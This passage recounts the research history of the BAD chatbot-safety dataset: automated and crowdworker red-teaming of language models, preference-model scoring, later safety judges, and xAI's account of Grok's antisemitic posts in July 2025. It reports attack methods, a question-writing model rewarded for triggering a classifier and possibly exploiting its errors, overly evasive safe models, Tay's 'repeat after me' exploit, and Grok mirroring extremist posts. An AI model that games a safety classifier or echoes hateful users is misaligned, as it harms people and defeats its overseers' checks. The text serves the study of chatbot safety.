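BAD stayed in use longer than the chatbots it came from. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used it to train a classifier and as a human baseline. They had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, then used the classifier to identify offensive replies. In the simplest method, they asked the question-writing model for a list of questions to ask someone. In another, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for questions that led to offensive replies.

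| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, from BAD | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Model, simple request | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Model, reinforcement learning, mild | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| Model, reinforcement learning, strong | 42.3% | 18.9% |

Even the simple request drew 18,444 offensive replies, because the model could write half a million questions. After the strongest training, the model's questions drew offensive replies far more often but were less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", such as questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The crowdworkers' questions were offensive more often than the model's, so the two methods tend to find different faults. All the counts depend on the BAD classifier, and a model rewarded for triggering a classifier may learn to exploit its mistakes. *No Offense Taken* (2023)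 repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, using GPT-2 to attack BlenderBot and the original BAD classifier to identify offensive replies.

Human attackers remained useful too. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, named the BAD study as one of the two closest to their own work at Anthropic. Their 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models with up to 52 billion parameters. As in the BAD study, the researchers suggested topics and told workers to avoid obvious profanity, and a minority of workers made most of the attacks, with about 50 people producing 80% of them.

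The main change was in the labels. Instead of marking a reply safe or unsafe, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful. A preference model then learned to give each reply a score *r*, from which it predicts how likely people are to prefer reply A to reply B:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}$$

If A scores two points higher, the predicted chance is 88%. Comparisons avoid the need for a fixed line between safe and unsafe. Among models trained with these scores as rewards, larger ones were harder to attack, but this was not true of models with no special training or only a prompt. Models that wrote 16 replies and kept the least harmful one were the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues found that these models tended to be evasive, as Facebook's safest chatbots had been.

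In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's preference models on BAD, whose conversations came from outside the company. The models gave significantly lower scores to chatbot replies labeled harmful in BAD. *Adversarial DPO* (2024) used 8,000 BAD conversations that ended in an unsafe reply to train a chatbot to avoid such replies.

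By 2025, researchers used the old data mainly to test newer safety judges. The safety competition in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* gave participants both BAD and the 2019 attacks. *RADAR* (2025), which combines several language models into one safety judge, used Anthropic's attacks and the 2021 DiaSafety collection.

### Which parts survive

Separate classifiers and adversarial conversation are both still in use. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), 48 master's students in Rome attacked language models over several turns, and Llama Guard, a Meta safety classifier, labelled each turn. The organizers also judged the conversations because such classifiers still make errors.

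Chatbots now use prepared replies mostly in emergencies. BlenderBot 3 had used them for messages about self-harm. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that checks conversations with its assistant, Claude, for signs of suicide risk and shows the user a banner with sources of human help.

Changing the subject at random, for example by offering to talk about Cheetos, has not lasted as well. The best of the prepared replies for BlenderBot 3x named the sensitive topic before asking to talk about something else, and Bai and colleagues trained their assistant to decline harmful requests politely. Unlike a random change of subject, both approaches let the user know why the chatbot has not answered.

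### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI stopped it from posting and four days later blamed a change to the software around the language model, not the model itself. For 16 hours, the change had exposed Grok to instructions that made it follow the lead of users' posts, including extremist ones.

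xAI experimented with the instructions and identified the lines responsible. These were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to prioritize matching a hateful thread over refusing to take part in it. Outsiders could not repeat these experiments, so this account relies on xAI's own report.

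Tay had also been online for about 16 hours, and both chatbots posted publicly on the same network, but their faults were different. Tay's "repeat after me" command let users dictate its words exactly, whereas Grok composed its own posts under instructions to imitate the people it was answering. If xAI's account is right, the model never changed, so Grok had not learned the abuse from its users that day either. Its fault was closer to BlenderBot's tendency to copy the tone of a conversation, except that Grok's developers had instructed it to do so.

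A filter for trolls in the training data would not have helped, because no training was involved. Removing a few lines of instructions corrected the cause, but only after the posts had appeared. A classifier that checked each reply before publication, as in the two-stage models of 2020, could have stopped openly antisemitic posts whatever their cause.
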